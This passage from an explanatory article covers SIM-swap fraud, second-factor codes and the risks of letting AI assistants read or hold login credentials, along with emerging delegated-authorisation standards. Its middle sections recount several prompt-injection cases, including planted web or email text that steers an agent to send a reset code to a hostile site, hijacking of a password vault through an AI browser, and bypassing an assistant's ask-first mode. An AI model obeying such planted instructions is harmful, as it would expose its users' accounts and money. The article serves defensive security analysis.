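Prosecutors said a phone shop accepted a fake identity card and handed over the number, and X then let whoever held the number reset the password. The SEC admitted that X had turned off two-factor authentication on the account in July 2023, at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble logging in, and that nobody had turned it back on. A text message alone was therefore enough to open the account. In May 2025 a judge sentenced Eric Council Jr., who had collected the number, to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit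 $50,000.

Phone companies have been held responsible for some losses. In March 2025, lawyers for the customer who lost about $38 million announced that an arbitrator had ordered T-Mobile to pay $33 million. The award is nearly twice the total losses in the 971 SIM-swapping complaints the FBI counted in 2025.

Terpin has had less success against AT&T, which he sued for more than $200 million. He had asked for extra security on his account after an earlier hijacking, and he says a shop employee bypassed it. The courts rejected most of his claims, but in September 2024 a federal appeals court let him pursue one under the communications law that requires carriers to protect customers' information. EPIC, a US privacy group, has asked regulators to close loopholes that let carriers escape liability in court.

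Both investors held cryptocurrency, which a thief can transfer irreversibly within minutes. People with ordinary bank accounts usually lose less, but the swap works the same way.

### US rules on moving a number

For more than a decade, US rules had barred phone companies from relying on easily found personal details to verify a caller who asked for a customer's call records. The ban did not cover requests for a new SIM, so a stranger could face a stricter check when asking for a list of someone's calls than when trying to take over that person's number.

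The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, set out to change this. The FCC (2023) adopted rules on both SIM changes and transfers to another company. According to HWG (2023), a law firm, they apply to prepaid and contract customers and to companies that resell other networks' service. Carriers must:

- verify a customer's identity before moving a number, and have a process for dealing with failed attempts;
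- notify the customer of any request;
- let customers lock their accounts against changes.

The rules also stop staff from seeing a caller's account information until the caller has proved who they are, according to the National Law Review. This would have prevented the hints callers received in 2019. Lee and colleagues had recommended nearly all of these measures.

Parts of the FCC's SIM-swapping order formally took effect on 8 January 2024, but the FCC postponed the most important requirements because they involve record-keeping, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget must approve. In 2024 the FCC decided that carriers need not comply with any of the new rules until that approval came, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). It refused a request to delay compliance until March 2025 regardless of when approval came, and told carriers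 to prepare for approval as early as November 2024.

The FCC's rules were approved on 15 January 2025, but the law firm Nelson Mullins explains that they still needed a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before they could take effect. It is unclear whether the FCC has published one. A customer who wants a lock on her number should ask her carrier what it offers, because the law may not yet guarantee one.

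The rules require carriers to keep information about SIM change requests for at least three years. EPIC also wanted carriers to report fraud to the regulator, but that duty doesn't appear in the law firms' summaries. Without such reports, carriers will hold the best data on SIM swapping in the US, and the public will have to rely on complaints.

### The phone company and the assistant as keepers

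Websites began texting login codes because nearly everyone had a phone. The security of every account that used those codes then depended partly on phone companies' checks, which were designed for customers with broken SIM cards, not for guarding bank accounts. Similarly, when someone connects their mailbox to an assistant to get summaries of their mail, the assistant can also read the login codes sent there.

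Phone carriers and AI assistants can both be deceived without a bank noticing, because the bank receives the right code and has no reason to suspect that a shop employee or a language model gave it away. In the Princeton test, employees had procedures but their computers did not enforce them, so a caller only needed one employee to make a mistake. A model trained to ignore instructions in emails is in a similar position. Lee and colleagues concluded that training staff would not be enough without technical safeguards. The same argument applies to assistants, probably more strongly, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of them.

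Account takeover through an AI assistant could affect many more people than SIM swapping. A SIM swapper has to deceive a phone company separately for each number, whereas one faulty check in Meta's support system exposed up to 20,225 people within weeks. The FBI received 6,665 complaints about SIM swaps from 2021 to 2025. The Meta figure is an upper bound on affected accounts and the FBI figure is a count of complaints, so they are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how many people an automated system's failure can affect.

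A SIM swap is easier to notice than account takeover through an AI assistant. A phone number normally works with only one SIM card at a time, so the owner loses service when the criminal gains it. PhoneArena points out that an owner at home on Wi-Fi may not realise that the phone has lost its connection, and Mat Honan's attackers needed only about half an hour. Still, losing service gives the owner a reason to call the phone company, which can reverse the change.

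An intruder who misuses someone's assistant can read her messages while her phone and email keep working. She may notice a code she didn't request, unless the intruder deletes it first, or find odd entries if she checks the assistant's history. Websites also get less warning than they do of a SIM swap. A bank can ask a phone network whether a number has recently moved to another SIM, but it has no comparable way to check whether a program has read the customer's mail.

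In the invented audit of ten accounts, a SIM swap alone would open seven, as many as a compromised assistant that reads both email and texts. The texted code opens the main email account, which opens most of the rest. If the woman protects her main email, bank and phone accounts with passkeys for login and recovery, a swap opens none of the ten, because every way in from her texts either goes through her email or also needs an authenticator code. A compromised assistant that reads her email would still put three at risk.

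But she can limit what an assistant receives, which she can't do with a phone number. Her carrier delivers every text sent to the number, so whoever takes it gets all of them, including those from her bank. She can lock the number against transfer, but if the lock fails, nothing else limits what the thief receives. With an assistant, she can connect her calendar but not her mail, keep her texts on a device the assistant can't reach, or disconnect the assistant in a minute. Its makers could also filter out messages that contain codes before they reach the model, although a filter would miss some.

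The phone companies' experience suggests that limits of this kind work better than trying to improve the judgement of whoever guards the account. T-Mobile credits locks and identity checks for its improvement, and the FCC's rules hide account details from staff until a caller has passed a check. Both reduce what a deceived employee can give away. Similarly, an assistant that never receives a code can't be tricked into revealing it by email.

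## Should an assistant ever hold a second factor?

An assistant that never receives a code can't leak one, but it also can't get past a login page that asks for one. Current products handle this in four ways, and several combine them.

### Four ways to supply a code

The simplest arrangement is for the user to type the code herself. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after she closes her laptop. When it reaches a login page, it stops and shows her a separate form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. She then enters her username, password and, if the site requires one, a code, which all go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password. It doesn't say the same about the code, though it tells users never to paste codes into the chat.

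Notebookcheck reports that shortly before OpenAI's cloud browser began accepting logins in August 2026, the company's documentation said it would not sign in anywhere. Now the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Spark, Google's personal assistant, also pauses a task and waits for the user when a site asks for a login in a remote browser.

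An assistant may also be able to read codes because it reads the mail or messages they arrive in. This access comes with the connector, though no company sells it as a feature. OpenAI warned of the risk in *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product it has since retired. In its example, a user asks the assistant to find a restaurant and lets it check her recent emails, and a malicious comment on a web page directs it to send a password reset code from Gmail to a hostile site. Brave had already demonstrated much the same attack on the Comet browser.

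With the user's permission, Spark can sign in using logins saved in Google Password Manager, which doesn't show the passwords to the model. It also draws on connected apps, and Notebookcheck lists cleaning up an inbox as one of its tasks. If a site emails its codes, Spark may therefore be able to both use the password and read the code.

In a more careful arrangement, a password manager fills in the code without showing it to the model. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a test version for paying customers on Macs. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for the login, and 1Password shows the owner which saved item Claude requested. She can approve it, choose another or refuse, and she confirms her choice with a biometric check such as a fingerprint.

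According to details published by 1Password, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password empties the fields before Claude looks again. It fills a login only on a site that matches the saved address, and it treats Claude's stated reason as unverified. An approval covers one session and lasts nine hours at most. 1Password also lists risks that it accepts. Malware running under the owner's account on the Mac can interfere with the process, and after a successful login only Claude's own safeguards limit what Claude does on the site.

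Finally, the assistant can have standing permission to use the codes, or the secret key that generates them. Browser Use, which makes software that lets AI agents operate browsers, generates authenticator codes automatically once the user supplies the key. It can also take passwords and codes from a connected 1Password vault, which it calls "zero-touch login". The model receives only a placeholder, as in 1Password's arrangement with Claude, but nobody approves the login.

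Bitwarden, another password manager, goes further and lets an assistant retrieve passwords and codes from the vault. Its founder demonstrated this with Claude. Bitwarden strongly recommends a model that the user hosts, and warns that some of its examples may not suit everyone.

| Who supplies the code | Can the model read it? | Does the owner act at each login? |
|---|---|---|
| The user types it | Probably not | Yes |
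| The assistant reads it in mail or texts | Yes | No |
| A password manager fills it in | No | Yes, by approving |
| The assistant holds the codes or the key | Yes with Bitwarden, no with Browser Use | No |

Letting an assistant hold the key that generates authenticator codes is riskier than letting it see a single code. Codes change every 30 seconds, and NIST's rules let a site accept each one only once, so a thief who copies a code has one chance to use it before it expires. A copied key keeps working until the owner sets up the authenticator again.

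### The case against

The argument against letting an assistant hold a second factor has three premises:

1. A second factor protects an account only if it can survive the failure of the first.
2. When an assistant holds both factors, one compromise takes both.
3. Strangers can compromise assistants often enough for this to matter.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Barker (2023), in *1Password and 2FA*, defends storing codes next to passwords but still insists that each factor must be "separate and distinct". The engineer who writes This Time Self-Hosted (2021) explains the usual worry with two locks whose keys hang on the same ring, so that a thief who steals the ring can open both. The same point in arithmetic is:

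P(both) = P(first) × P(second given first)

Suppose a person has a 2% chance of losing her password to a criminal in a given year and a 1% chance of losing her second factor. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 2% × 1% = 0.02%, or one person in 5,000. If a criminal who gets the password always gets the second factor too, the chance rises to 2%, or one person in 50. These figures are invented, but the hundredfold gap depends only on the 1% chance of losing the second factor by itself.

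Few people keep their login factors fully separate even without an assistant. Many have their saved passwords and authenticator app on the same phone, and Barker points out that such an app adds no true second factor. An assistant weakens the separation further.

The second premise is true only of losses that happen through the assistant. Suppose a quarter of this person's password losses come from a compromised assistant, which exposes the code as well, and the rest come from leaks elsewhere, where the code still stops the attacker 99 times in 100. Then P(second given first) is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 1%, or about 26%, and the chance of losing both is about 0.5%. That is about 26 times the chance if the two losses were independent. On these figures, codes held by the assistant would still stop about three-quarters of the takeovers that a lost password would otherwise allow, compared with 99%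 for codes kept apart.

The evidence is thinnest for the third premise. Zenity and others have taken control of assistants in demonstrations, but nobody has published how often criminals do it to ordinary users, so the quarter in the example could be far too high or too low. Some researchers think the rate shouldn't decide the matter. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that nobody can rely on a language model to keep a secret, whatever its instructions, so reusable credentials should stay outside it. The paper is about the keys that programs use. Its experiments show that an agent in one product could complete a service call without holding the key, but they don't measure how often models leak secrets.

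A stranger's email can mislead a model wherever it runs, so hosting the model at home also fails to answer the argument against letting it hold a second factor. In *Bitwarden MCP server*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, a user objected that the chatbot could extract anything in the vault, including codes. The company replied that customers can host both the vault and the model themselves. Self-hosting does keep the passwords away from an AI company's servers.

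### "Password managers already do this"

Millions of people keep second-factor codes in the same place as their passwords without using an assistant, and 1Password has offered this since 2015. If that is acceptable, letting an assistant hold both may seem no worse.

Defenders of the practice have a good case. Ask Leo!'s *Should I Use My Password Vault for Two-Factor Authentication As Well?* argues that an intruder is very unlikely to get into the vault, and that the second factor still protects the account if the password leaks some other way. Barker thinks a separate app helps only in the rare case that an attacker has the owner's 1Password login details but not her device. Barker works for a company that sells code storage, but the same reasoning applies to the three-quarters of losses in the example that don't involve the assistant. As a compromise for worried readers, Didier Stevens,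 who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, suggests keeping passwords in one password manager and code keys in another, with a different master password for each.

But password managers and assistants face different risks. A password manager fills in a login only if the page's address matches the one it has saved. It doesn't interpret messages from strangers, so a well-written email can't change what it does. If an assistant can operate the password manager freely, this protection is lost, as happened when Zenity reached a whole 1Password vault through Comet. 1Password's browser extension now hides its buttons in any tab that an assistant controls.

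1Password tells customers to keep the two-factor code for their 1Password account in a different app, because storing it in the vault would be like putting "the key to a safe inside the safe itself". The same reasoning applies to a mailbox that can reset other accounts.

In the bank frauds the FBI describes, people typed codes into fake sites or gave them to callers. A password manager that checks the site's address won't do either. Approving a login through a password manager may therefore be safer than typing the code for someone who is easily hurried, even though it gives them less direct control.

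### "Stolen sessions skip the code anyway"

A thief who copies a session token never has to enter a code, and neither does an intruder who controls an assistant in a browser where the owner is already signed in. Yet Goldberg (2018), in *What does “MFA” mean?*, a 1Password paper, reported that some users thought a second factor made it safe to handle secrets on an infected computer.

The code does little during an ordinary signed-in day. It matters for logins from new devices, account recovery and step-up checks. These are also the points at which an intruder can turn temporary access into control, by changing the password, replacing the recovery address or sending money. An intruder who has only a session loses it when the owner signs out everywhere, but one who can also answer requests for codes may be able to lock the owner out first. The code's limited role is a good reason not to expect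 too much protection from it, but an even stronger reason to keep it away from the assistant.

The two safer arrangements also have limits. Typing a code into OpenAI's form, or approving a login in 1Password, starts a session in which the assistant can act. When the owner is prompted to let Claude sign in to a shop, she can't tell from the prompt what Claude will do there. A site with good step-up checks would require another code before anything serious. 1Password's description doesn't make clear whether the owner would then see a new prompt, or whether her earlier approval would cover the second code until the session ended. If the earlier approval did cover it, a hijacked assistant could pass the step-up check without her.

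### "Some tasks have to run without me"

People want assistants to download invoices overnight or watch for a cheaper flight while they are at work. If a person has to supply every code, those tasks can fail just because the owner is asleep.

Most tasks need only a logged-in session, not a fresh code. ChatGPT's cloud browser can reuse yesterday's login and pauses when it expires, so withholding the second factor usually just delays the task. Some sites ask for a code every time. If a program enters that code with nobody present, the code works as a second password. It still stops someone who has only the first password, but it no longer shows that the owner is there. When a task can't wait, it is safer to give the assistant an account with few rights and nothing else in it, and to connect a vault that holds only that login. Browser Use also lets customers restrict an agent to named sites,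 which limits the damage further.

A fairer version of this objection is that people abandon security that gets in their way. SEC staff did this with the agency's X account before a SIM swapper took it over. In the invented figures, an owner who turns off her second factor because her assistant keeps stopping raises her risk from 0.02% to 2%, while one who lets the assistant hold it raises hers to about 0.5%. If those are really her only choices, she should let the assistant hold it.

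### "Some people need help logging in"

For some disabled and older people, two independent factors were never realistic. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the chapter of its 2025 guidelines on login methods, says people often need to share devices, such as a family phone that receives codes, and tells public websites to let several people register the same one. If a man with poor eyesight relies on his daughter to read his codes to him, an assistant could read them when she is away so that he doesn't miss a bill.

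This is the strongest objection to a flat ban. A rule that locks him out of his own bank every week to prevent a theft that may never happen is a bad rule for him. That doesn't mean the assistant must read or store his codes. The hard part for him is finding six small digits and copying them before they expire, and a password manager can do that after a single approval.

Approval helps only someone who can judge the request. A person with dementia might approve anything, so a trusted relative would have to decide instead. 1Password currently shows the prompt in its app on the Mac where Claude is working, so the relative would need to be at that Mac. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system in which a named person approves risky actions, possibly on a different device from the assistant's. The system is designed for software developers and isn't fully built, but a relative in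 another city could use something similar.

### "Most accounts aren't worth this trouble"

The owner of a music subscription can reasonably let an assistant handle its second-factor codes, because they protect some playlists and a monthly fee. When no payment card is attached, she loses little even if an attacker takes over the account.

It is hard to tell which accounts are low-stakes. These accounts hold no money or private messages, can't be used to speak in the owner's name and can't help anyone open another account. Many accounts meet this definition, but a mailbox never does. In the audit of ten invented accounts, the old mailbox looked worthless, yet it gave access to the social network account. The online store gave access to no other account, but it had the owner's card on file.

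### Where standards bodies, companies and researchers stand

NIST's chapter doesn't mention AI assistants, so its position on them has to be inferred from NIST's rules for other purposes. Some of those rules leave room for assistants. Sites must let people use password managers, and owners may copy the key that generates their authenticator codes into synced storage that meets NIST's requirements. Storing codes near passwords is therefore not a violation in itself.

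Other NIST rules also count against the looser arrangements. Besides barring emailed codes, NIST accepts a text message as separate from the login only if the device doesn't pass information between the two without the user's participation. An assistant that reads a texted code on a phone and enters it in the browser, with nobody watching, appears to fail that condition. NIST also has a requirement called authentication intent, under which the user must respond explicitly to each login request, so that malware can't use her login methods without her knowledge. Typing a code from an authenticator app counts as intent. If a program produces and enters the code, the site receives the same digits and could wrongly accept them as evidence that she was there. NIST requires intent only at its highest assurance level.

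The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, takes the clearest position. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says that users should be able to let agents sign in for them without the agents holding "raw user credentials". Andrew Shikiar, its chief executive, argues that every login on the internet assumes a person at the keyboard. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group writing the new standard, so some of the companies whose assistants now ask for passwords and codes will help decide what replaces those passwords and codes. The alliance also has an interest in a solution that uses its own technology.

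The password manager 1Password has committed to keeping secrets from the model. In *The security principles guiding 1Password's approach to AI*, DePriest (2025) wrote that raw credentials should never enter a model's context and that fixed rules should decide who gets access. DePriest also wanted users to approve requests in a system prompt rather than in the chat, where a model might ask for one thing while the user unknowingly granted another. Bitwarden offers both approaches. It has the server that hands codes to the assistant, and it is testing a toolkit that inserts a login into a task after a person approves it. It advises testers to use sample data for now. Both companies sell to people who want assistants to log in, so neither has much reason to advise against it.

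Assistant makers agree that a model shouldn't see passwords, and Anthropic extends this to one-time codes. It still warns that browser-based AI "carries risk" even with a password manager. OpenAI seems to have little confidence in emailed codes for its own accounts. Customers who turn on its optional Advanced Account Security must sign in with passkeys or security keys, and can no longer use emailed or texted codes. Yet with a Gmail connector, ChatGPT can read the codes that other companies email to the user.

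Independent writers mostly focus on limiting what the assistant can reach. *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, a guide by a software developer, favours letting a password manager fill in the login. If the agent works in a browser where the owner has already signed in, the guide recommends giving it a separate browser profile with only the accounts it needs. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, CNET's password manager expert, Joe Supan, would normally be very wary of giving an AI agent access to a password manager, but thought 1Password had several good guardrails, above all the biometric check at each login.

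Ganesan rejects lending a human's login to an agent and wants agents to have their own keys. Passkeys also work against such lending, because each use requires a human gesture that an unattended program can't supply. 1Password for Claude doesn't currently support passkeys, which is inconvenient but prevents the assistant from accessing accounts that accept only a passkey.

### Which arrangement for which account

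The arguments support different answers for different accounts. The main mailbox, phone account, bank and password manager should have the strictest rules, because each holds money or can be used to get into other accounts. "Ordinary accounts" here means accounts such as social networks and shops with a saved card.

| Arrangement | Mailbox, phone account, bank, password manager | Ordinary accounts | Low-stakes accounts |
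|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the code | Occasionally, signing out afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant reads codes in mail or texts | No | Avoid | Tolerable |
| A password manager fills in the code | Only for someone who needs the help | Yes, with approval each time | Yes |
| The assistant holds the codes or the key | No | Only in an account made for the task | Yes, if the task can't wait |

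An assistant should not store second-factor codes for a mailbox or bank, however rarely criminals hijack assistants. A single takeover can spread from the mailbox to other accounts or empty the bank account, while storing the codes saves the owner only a few seconds at each login. She gains even less for the mailbox, since a connector already lets the assistant read mail without logging in as her.

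For ordinary accounts, a password manager is slightly preferable to a typed code, mostly because it checks the site's address. The typed code would be preferable if one approval also covered later step-up checks.

The rule about mail is the hardest to follow, because many sites email reset links whatever second factor the owner has chosen. In the invented audit, an email-reading assistant put three accounts at risk, and passkeys on three accounts did not reduce that number. It would fall to zero if the woman used an address the assistant can't read for her online store and for recovering her old mailbox. The assistant could still summarize the rest of her mail.

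## What can replace handing an assistant your logins?

When a password manager fills in a login for Claude, the model never sees the password, but the assistant still gets an ordinary signed-in session. Until the site asks for further verification, the assistant can do whatever the owner could do there. Standards groups and companies are working on ways to give assistants more limited access: a permission in the assistant's own name, a login that works on only one machine, an approval for each risky step, and a signed limit on spending.

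### A permission in the assistant's own name

Delegated access builds on OAuth, the standard behind most connectors, which lets a program use an account without learning the password. South describes a version in which the token names both the user who gave the permission and the assistant that uses it. For a calendar, it would work like this:

1. The assistant identifies itself to the calendar service as a registered program.
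2. The owner signs in on the service's own page and sees what the assistant is asking for.
3. The service issues a token with both names, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The service checks that the action is on the list and logs it under both names.
5. The token expires, or the owner cancels it. Her own login keeps working.

The two names matter most after something has gone wrong. Today, services often log an assistant's request as if the user had made it, so neither she nor the service can later separate her actions from the assistant's. The list and the expiry time also limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. A token that covers only the calendar can't open her mail, but one that permits reading mail still exposes every password-reset link in the mailbox, regardless of whose name is on the token.

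Cancelling a token is harder when assistants pass work to one another. Suppose a travel assistant hands the hotel search to a second assistant. The travel assistant can ask the original service for a narrower token to pass on, which is slower but lets the service cancel everything later. Some newer kinds of token let it make the narrower copy without contacting the service, but the owner then has no sure way to cancel that copy at once. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting tokens by number of uses as well as by time, to reduce the harm if cancellation comes late.

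None of this affects an assistant that clicks through websites in the owner's browser, because it uses her session and never asks for a token. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have such assistants sign their web requests, so that a site could tell which company runs them, but not what the owner has allowed them to do.

### Logins that work on only one machine

Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. The intruder who took Drift's tokens in 2025 could read customers' data from outside Drift's systems.

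A service can keep a stolen token from working on its own by tying it to a cryptographic key. The assistant's machine creates a private key and keeps it, and the service records the matching public key when it issues the token. The assistant then signs each request, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature. The usual method for OAuth tokens dates from 2023. The OpenID Foundation's security rules for bank transfers and other high-risk services already require this method or a similar one.

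Chrome's device-bound sessions apply the same idea to login cookies, but the browser proves it has the key only when it renews a cookie, not at every request, so a copied cookie may work for a short time. There seems to be no public count of the websites that support them.

The protection is only as good as the place where the key is kept. Ganesan proposes four levels that a service could check:

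| Level | Where the key is kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store, without separate hardware |
| 2 | In a security chip |
| 3 | In protected hardware that also isolates the assistant's own code |

At level 0, an infostealer can copy the key along with the token. The OpenClaw user whose stolen files Hudson Rock examined lost both.

At level 2, the Drift tokens would have been useless on the intruder's own machines. But the intruder had been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to send requests from there until somebody noticed. Someone who misleads an assistant has the same advantage, because the assistant sends the requests from the right machine with the right signature.

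### An approval that covers one action

Many assistants ask the user before they act, but that question usually comes from the assistant's own software, and Zenity got past Claude's ask-first mode in a demonstration. It is safer for the bank or shop to hold the action until the owner confirms it with them directly. An OpenID Foundation standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, already allows this. When an assistant asks for a transfer, the bank sends an approval request to the owner's phone and waits. The owner can answer an hour later, and the assistant can do other work until then. A thief using a copied chatbot session on another computer would never see the approval request.

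A passkey is a good way to answer an approval request, but its signature normally proves only that someone logged in. White (2026), in *Authentication does not equal authorization*, points out that this doesn't show what the person intended. To show that, the owner's device has to sign something calculated from the action itself, including the amount and the recipient. Then her approval of a €40 gas bill can't be used for a €4,000 transfer.

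Companies have begun to address this gap. In *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, McConvey (2026) describes a proposal from iProov, which sells face verification, to tie one machine-readable action to proof that a person was present and approved it. In *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, Burt (2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint checks for AI agents.

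The bank should also write the description that the owner reads, based on the transfer it is about to make. In the OpenID method, the assistant can supply a message explaining the request, which is useful when the owner set the task hours earlier. But if a planted email has misled the assistant, its message could be misleading too, and she would approve a false description even though her passkey is sound.

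Even an accurate prompt helps only if the account owner reads it. South expects people with many assistants to approve requests by reflex. His example is an advertising assistant told to move budget toward whatever gets the most clicks, which could lead to hundreds of separate changes within seconds. South argues this without measuring it, but criminals have already worn down owners with repeated login prompts. An assistant that asks 20 times a day produces about 7,300 prompts a year, and one careless approval is enough for an attacker. If it asks only about payments and changes to an account's recovery settings, the yearly total might be 100.

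South also suggests letting users approve a goal, such as booking a trip, which the system turns into narrow permissions, or having services ask for approval only when a request looks unusual. Both would mean fewer prompts but more actions that nobody checks.

### Signed spending limits

Card payments assume that a person is present at the checkout. When nobody is, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the companies involved check mandates, which are signed digital statements of what a user has authorised. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says one mandate covers what the user wants to buy and another covers how the user wants to pay.

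If she is at the screen, she sees the finished basket and approves it. If she isn't, she signs her limits beforehand. Suppose she wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale:

1. She signs two "open" mandates. One names the seller and the tickets. The other names the card, a budget of $150 and the dates when the assistant may buy. Both identify the assistant by its public key.
2. The assistant finds two seats for $138 and signs "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase with its own key.
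3. The companies handling the payment receive the closed mandates, which link back to the limits she signed. According to AP2's specification, they always receive closed mandates, whether or not she was present.
4. The payment processor accepts or rejects the payment and returns a signed receipt.

Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained*, a guide by a payments company, adds that the specification recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. Users can also limit how often the assistant may buy.

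Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, provides proof of what a user approved. It ties her instructions to a cryptographic key, usually one on her own device. The shop, the card network and the bank that issued the card can each check this proof without relying on the assistant company's records, and each can get a version limited to the details it needs.

A signed limit does not prevent fraud, but it caps the loss:

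largest loss = the smaller of (total budget) and (limit per order × number of orders allowed)

If a user lets an assistant spend up to $60 a week on groceries for 13 weeks and sets no total limit, a misled assistant could waste $780. A total limit of $200 would cap the loss at $200. The mandate needs both limits, because a limit per order doesn't restrict the number of orders.

Within those limits the assistant can still buy the wrong thing. In the ticket example, text planted on the seller's page could steer it to worse seats for the full $150. Eco's listed limits also don't include a delivery address, so a changed address, as in Zenity's Atlas demonstration, could send permitted goods from a permitted shop to a thief.

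The limit also applies to the assistant, not the card. Whoever bought gift subscriptions through cyborghound's Claude account used a card already saved there. A mandate would have stopped those purchases only if the seller had refused to charge the card without one, and sellers have little reason to refuse while most customers still pay without mandates.

### One purchase through the Agent Authenticator

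Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design published in November 2026, combines the assistant's own permission, a key the assistant can't copy and approval by passkey. Nobody has built the whole system, so there are no measurements of its speed, cost or ease of use. Its examples are programming tasks, but a purchase shows how the parts would fit together. Suppose the woman from the audit wants an assistant to buy printer ink from her online store.

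She first sets up the permission:

1. The program that runs the assistant asks the store to register it, and the store replies with a one-time number.
2. The authenticator, a separate program that the language model can't control, creates a private key in the computer's security chip. The key is for this store only. The authenticator sends the store evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
3. The authenticator shows her a mandate in plain language. It says which assistant may use which store, what it may do there, which actions need her fresh approval and when the permission ends. She signs it with her passkey.
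4. The store checks everything and attaches the assistant's key to her account, where she can cancel it without changing her own login.

A month later, the printer runs low:

1. The assistant asks to order ink. The program running it takes the store's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which site the signature is for.
2. The store sends a fresh challenge, and the authenticator checks that the mandate covers this store and this action and hasn't expired.
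3. Because she listed purchases as needing approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the order to her phone. She approves with her passkey, and the approval is valid for that order alone.
4. The authenticator signs the request. The store checks both signatures, the mandate and a counter that has to rise each time. If the counter has not risen, someone may have cloned the key, and the store cancels it.
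5. The store issues a short-lived token tied to the assistant's key, and the assistant places the order. The authenticator keeps a signed record.

A fake store would get nothing useful, since the assistant has no key for its address. An infostealer couldn't copy the key from the chip. Malware could still request a signature from the authenticator, which is supposed to refuse any program it did not launch. Ganesan admits that this check is weaker on most desktop computers, because the operating system can't prove which program sent the request, and that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat it. But the malware couldn't forge the user's approval.

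Ganesan compared the design with five incidents involving programming assistants or developers' credentials, and judged that it would have blocked three and limited the damage in the other two. In one of those three, criminals collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, because any program on a machine could read the keys stored there. These are the designer's own judgements about a system that has not been built, but keys locked in a chip would clearly have been harder to collect.

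### What a misled assistant could still reach

In the audit of ten invented accounts, an assistant that could read the woman's email put three other accounts at risk. The table shows how much each change would help against an intruder who copies the assistant's token and against one who misleads the assistant with a planted message.

| What the assistant has | At risk if someone copies the token | At risk if someone misleads the assistant |
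|---|---|---|
| A token to read mail | 3 | 3 |
| The same token, tied to a key in a chip | 0 | 3 |
| A token for the calendar only | 0 | 0 |
| A token to read mail, while the store and old mailbox require passkey approval for password resets | 0 | 0 |

Tying the token to a chip does not protect against a planted message. The measures in the bottom row protect all three accounts, even though only two sites have changed their rules, because the social network was reachable only through the old mailbox. This assumes that she refuses any reset she didn't request, and that neither site will accept an emailed link alone if she says she has lost her passkey. Rules that strict would also lock some honest owners out of their accounts.

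Spending limits could reduce what an intruder spends at the store, but they aren't in the table because they don't change which accounts the intruder can enter.

### Where the standards stand

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that two of its groups are working on these problems. The Agentic Authentication group, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, will define how people let assistants sign in and act for them. The Payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard have given to the alliance.

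PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance gave no date for draft specifications. It doesn't appear to have published any as of early December 2026. Its recent announcements include working documents for digital wallets, but none for AI agents. PPC Land also reports that only organisations paying at least $30,250 a year can chair a group. Smaller members can contribute, but the companies that sell assistants and process payments are better placed to lead.

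Other bodies have got no further. In September, the Internet Engineering Task Force group that maintains OAuth met to consider whether the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with little human involvement. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the proposals under discussion there are not accepted standards. By December there were two unrelated proposals, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

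OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched a rival to AP2 in September 2025. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for card companies to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange that information today. McConvey's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026) describes new shopping agents arriving in September while card companies and standards bodies were still building the frameworks.

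Companies sell some parts of a replacement. FusionAuth, which makes login software for other companies' websites, has added a way to exchange a user's token for one that an assistant can use on the user's behalf. Microsoft and Okta sell systems that give each assistant in a workplace its own identity. An employer can require its own systems to use these tools, but a person with accounts at 50 unrelated companies can't make those companies adopt them.

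### How common static keys still are

Tool servers are small programs that connect an assistant to a service such as a database or a calendar. Most follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to tools. The best available count of what they use instead of your login comes from the security company Astrix, which analysed 5,205 open-source servers in 2025. Ganesan reports that 88% needed a credential and 53% relied on API keys or similar static tokens, which usually work from anywhere until somebody cancels them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the standard on which delegated access depends.

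Astrix sells protection for such credentials. It also counted an abandoned hobby project the same as a server with thousands of users, so its figures can't show what share of people are exposed, and they may have improved since. But people do leave these keys where others can find them. Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The survey found 24,008 secrets in the settings files for such servers on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them still worked.

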